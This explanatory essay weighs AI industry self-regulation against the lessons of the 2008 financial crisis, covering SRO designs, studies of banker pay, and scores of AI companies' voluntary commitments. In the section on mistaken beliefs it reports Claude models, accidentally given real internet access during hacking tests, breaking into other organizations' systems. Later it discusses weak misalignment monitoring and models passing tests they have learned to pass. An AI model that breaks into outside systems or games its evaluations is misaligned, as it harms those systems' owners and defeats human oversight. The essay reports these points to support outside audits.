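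A broader defense of self-regulation appears in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. It draws on a paper by Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, who argues that statutes become outdated faster than the technology they are meant to control. Gavoor also says companies have a selfish reason to govern themselves well, because effective rules of their own reduce the threat of outside regulation.

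This reason is better than trust alone, but it depends on a government that might step in. In 2026 the threat of intervention was uncertain. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and had promised to make AI regulation a priority, but one Columbia professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the September accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

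City Journal describes arrangements ranging from professional ethics to private bodies with enforcement powers from Congress. Its most prominent example, the brokers' regulator FINRA, is at the far end of that range, so it is not self-regulation in the sense used here. City Journal also suggests a similar authority for digital technology, which industry would design and Congress would then empower.

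### What a supervised body would add

Thomas explains how FINRA differs from a club. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it cannot simply leave if it dislikes the rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, funded by industry fees. The SEC requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Major changes need SEC approval after public comment, which often takes a few months. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a member, and the member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

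For AI, Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join an SRO. He would build the SRO from the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that, he writes, includes every major frontier company except xAI. For example, if a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the company released the model without doing so, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

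Gadinis wants the rule-writers to be independent of both the companies and the White House. His model is international accounting. Professional accounting bodies founded a standards committee in 1973, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who cut ties with their firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009, securities regulators have had a veto only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. For AI, a similar board would write the standard, and independent auditors would check whether each company had followed it.

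| Arrangement | Who writes the rules? | Can a company stay out? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The companies | Yes | Nobody, for the breach itself |
| Standards Authority planned in September 2026 | The companies | Yes | Undecided |
| Supervised SRO | A body of companies and independent directors, subject to an agency's approval | No | The SRO and the agency |
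| Independent standards board | Experts without ties to the companies | Yes, unless a law requires the standard | Public authorities, where a law requires the standard |

Greenspan's admission does not directly count against a supervised SRO, because he had presumed that banks would protect their shareholders without compulsion, and an SRO compels its members. An SRO also relies on a belief he never gave up, that people inside an industry understand its risks best. Steele would allow such bodies only a narrow role alongside public oversight, and Thomas's plan includes that oversight from the start.

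The crisis as a whole is less reassuring. The brokerage arms of the big investment banks were under compulsory regulation, which Cox praised for protecting customers, but rules about how firms treat their clients did not prevent Lehman's bankruptcy. Industry bodies can also go easy on their members. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had been avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide, and the SEC later required more public representatives on the governing board. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical broker.

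Gadinis's auditors could have a similar weakness. The credit rating agencies were also supposed to be outside checkers, but they took their fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and Waxman's committee heard that they had sacrificed their standards to win sales. An AI auditor that depended on a few large clients would face the same pressure unless someone other than those clients chose and paid it.

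An SRO would also probably underestimate any danger that its whole industry underestimated, and only the supervising agency could then correct its rules. Thomas therefore wants an agency "willing to intervene", unlike Greenspan's Fed, which was unwilling to intervene in subprime lending.

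## Evidence on why lenders failed and whether AI companies keep their promises

Greenspan told Waxman's committee that he did not fully understand why lenders had failed to protect their own shareholders. Economists have offered two main explanations. The people taking the risks may have expected to do well even if their firm collapsed, or they may not have seen the danger.

### Executive pay at Bear Stearns and Lehman

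*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) uses securities filings to add up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. They received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, well above what their shares had been worth at the start of the period. The executives kept their bonuses when the banks failed in 2008, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most or all of their money. These findings contradict what most commentators assumed after the collapses, that the executives had lost their fortunes too. Had that been true, pay would be an unlikely cause of the failures, since the executives would have been gambling largely with their own money.

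*Paid to Fail* (2010), a summary of the research, asked whether the banks had taken on more risk and debt because of "hubris and errors in judgment" or because of flawed incentives. It concluded only that nobody could rule out pay as a cause. A study of two failed banks can't go much further, because without a comparison group it cannot show whether executives at the banks that survived had cashed out just as much. The executives at Bear and Lehman also still held a great deal of stock at the end, and would have been richer if their firms had survived.

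### Chief executives with more to lose

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) compared nearly a hundred large American banks, using each chief executive's pay and shareholdings at the end of 2006 and the bank's performance from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did no better than the others, and there was some evidence that they did worse, which counts against the idea that poor alignment with shareholders caused the trouble. Banks that relied more on stock options or cash bonuses did not do worse either. The chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crash, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz estimated their average loss at $30 million or more, though the median was nearer $5 million.

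This finding and the Bear and Lehman study can both be right, although they appear to conflict. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured what executives lost in the crash, while Bebchuk and colleagues measured what they had already collected in cash. Suppose an executive owns $100 million of stock in 2000. Over the next seven years he collects $60 million in bonuses, sells $140 million of stock and receives new shares as part of his pay. By 2007 he holds $150 million of stock, which then becomes worthless. He has lost $150 million in the crash, but he has also collected $200 million in cash since 2000, twice the value of the stock he started with.

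The result is less surprising given how much banks borrow. A bank might fund every $100 of assets with $5 from shareholders and $95 from creditors. It can then make a bet with a 90 percent chance of gaining $5 and a 10 percent chance of losing $50.

- For shareholders, the expected gain is $4.50 and the expected loss is 50 cents, because they cannot lose more than their $5. On average they come out $4 ahead.
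- For everyone together, the expected gain is still $4.50 but the expected loss is $5, so on average the bet loses 50 cents.

A chief executive who cares only about the shareholders takes this bet even though they lose everything one time in ten, so the loss does not prove that he neglected their interests. Greenspan may therefore have conceded too much, because lenders could have been pursuing their self-interest while creditors or taxpayers bore most of the potential losses.

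Fahlenbrach and Stulz thought it plausible that chief executives had taken risks they believed were good for shareholders, and that the risks had then turned out badly. But their study covers only chief executives, and the traders and loan officers below them may have had much worse incentives.

### What the managers did with their own houses

Neither study can show what bankers believed. To look for evidence of this, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used public records to trace when mid-level managers bought and sold their own homes. They drew about 400 managers from the attendance list of a 2006 securitisation conference and compared them with two groups of about the same size, stock analysts who did not cover home builders and lawyers who did not specialise in property.

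A securitisation manager who knew that a crash was coming might have sold a house between 2004 and 2006, or at least put off buying a second or larger one. On average the managers did neither, and certain groups of them were particularly aggressive in buying more housing. In the preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also looked at property lawyers, who did better with their own homes than the managers did. This is some evidence against the view that the people closest to a product understand it best, although the lawyers' better timing could also be luck.

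The draft said that the findings "cast doubt" on the view that Wall Street employees had knowingly ignored the risks. The published version concludes only that an explanation based on incentives also needs to account for beliefs. The caution seems right, because people buy houses for many reasons, such as a new baby or a large bonus. The study also tests what managers thought about house prices, not about the loans. A manager could have known that borrowers were lying about their incomes and still have expected rising prices to cover the debt.

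Incentives can also shape what people sincerely believe. Someone who earns a living by packaging mortgages has little reason to look hard for signs that mortgages are dangerous. Data on house purchases cannot show whether the resulting optimism came from incentives or was an innocent mistake.

Together, the three studies are evidence against the simplest incentives explanation, that bankers saw the crash coming and took the money anyway. They don't rule out that bankers' high pay gave them a reason not to worry. The case for incentives would be stronger if private messages from many firms showed that managers predicted heavy losses on loans they were still buying, or if a comparison of many banks showed that those whose executives had cashed out the most before 2007 had also taken the most risk. The case for mistaken beliefs would be stronger if staff whose pay did not depend on mortgages,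 such as in-house risk analysts, had been just as optimistic.

### What each explanation implies for AI

If bad incentives were the main cause, the remedy is to change them. A company could pay its executives in shares that they cannot sell for years, and take back bonuses after a serious incident. The timing of share sales may soon matter at Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public. Legal liability and rules that bind every company would also change incentives. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results are a reason for caution about the popular remedy of giving executives more stock. It aligns their interests with those of shareholders, and decisions that benefit shareholders can harm everyone else.

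Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with, because a company can make a promise sincerely, believe it is keeping it, and be wrong. Something like this happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's disclosure in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on exchanges with its contractors for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a personal security blog, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic then downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, when it had presumably assumed that the filters were on.

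A second case involved tests of hacking ability. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three such incidents and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

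Anthropic disclosed three incidents but missed a fourth, and nobody there stood to gain from missing it. The fourth came to light because an outsider was about to receive the raw records, which is a better argument for outside checks than any suspicion about motives. It also suggests that auditors need the raw records. An auditor who reads only the company's own account will probably repeat the company's mistakes, much as an investor in 2006 who relied on credit ratings repeated the rating agencies' mistakes.

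### Scoring the White House commitments

The fullest study of whether AI companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

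The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which had signed about a year after the first group, came last with 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
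| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Securing model weights | 23% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

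Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score for securing them is low, though the paper gives it as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, apparently because Palantir gets zero in one and full marks in the other. The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly due to companies that make no audio or images, which got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9 percent.

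The results fit fairly well with the cynical view that companies mostly keep the promises that benefit them. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

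But a company could miss a point without breaking its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish what they were doing, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The original text also covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that never built one could arguably have kept its word by doing nothing. Other scores were too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for fairly small steps, and Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

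The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI might have hired outside testers anyway. Even a score of 100 percent would show only that a company did what it promised, but the argument from 2008 depends on whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues also found little evidence on whether compulsory rules work better, because those rules are so recent.

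### Promises that change

A score of this kind also misses cases where a company changes its promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. The third version, from 2026, dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed this among the company's lapses, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility (exchange reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, so a company that can withdraw the promise at that moment gives up little by making it, even though the flexibility may well be sensible.

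Amodei replied with a list of steps that had lost Anthropic money or political favor over the previous year. They include backing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular; filtering requests about biology very strictly; delaying its Mythos model; and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, accepts that it made substantial sacrifices, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down part of their training after a run of misalignment incidents in 2026. These actions are better evidence of good faith than anything in the 2023 scores, because the companies gave something up to take them. They also show that a company can act responsibly without having promised to, so they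 are weaker evidence about whether its promises bind it.

Newer scoring tends to grade safety in general, so readers can use it to see which company is more careful, but not whether a company kept a particular promise. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies. Anthropic came first and led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements", and the industry did very badly on preparing for existential risks (Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

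### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers can check more than public documents allow. Anthropic publishes periodic reports that rate the risk of catastrophe from its models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating for a different danger, harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low".

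Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that second rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was correct, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the models' limits keep the risk low, that reassurance will fade as the models improve.

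METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as "relatively lightweight". It could test the company's reasoning but had little chance of finding a fact that the company had missed. It did see examples left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

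METR had much wider access for its next assessment, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where the redactions mattered, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

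It is also unclear how well anyone could audit an AI company at present. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An AI company's auditor may have to rely on tests that the model has learned to pass, whereas a bank's auditor can at least count the bank's capital.

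People who distrust AI companies should trust them somewhat more if outsiders with access to raw records find that several companies kept specific, costly promises for some years, and that similar companies that had made no such promise behaved worse. People who trust the companies should trust them less if companies keep weakening their promises shortly before they would have to act on them, or if an auditor finds a serious breach that a company knew about and concealed. The September 2026 accord commits its signers to independent audits, which could provide either kind of evidence if the auditors see more than the companies' own reports and can publish what they find.
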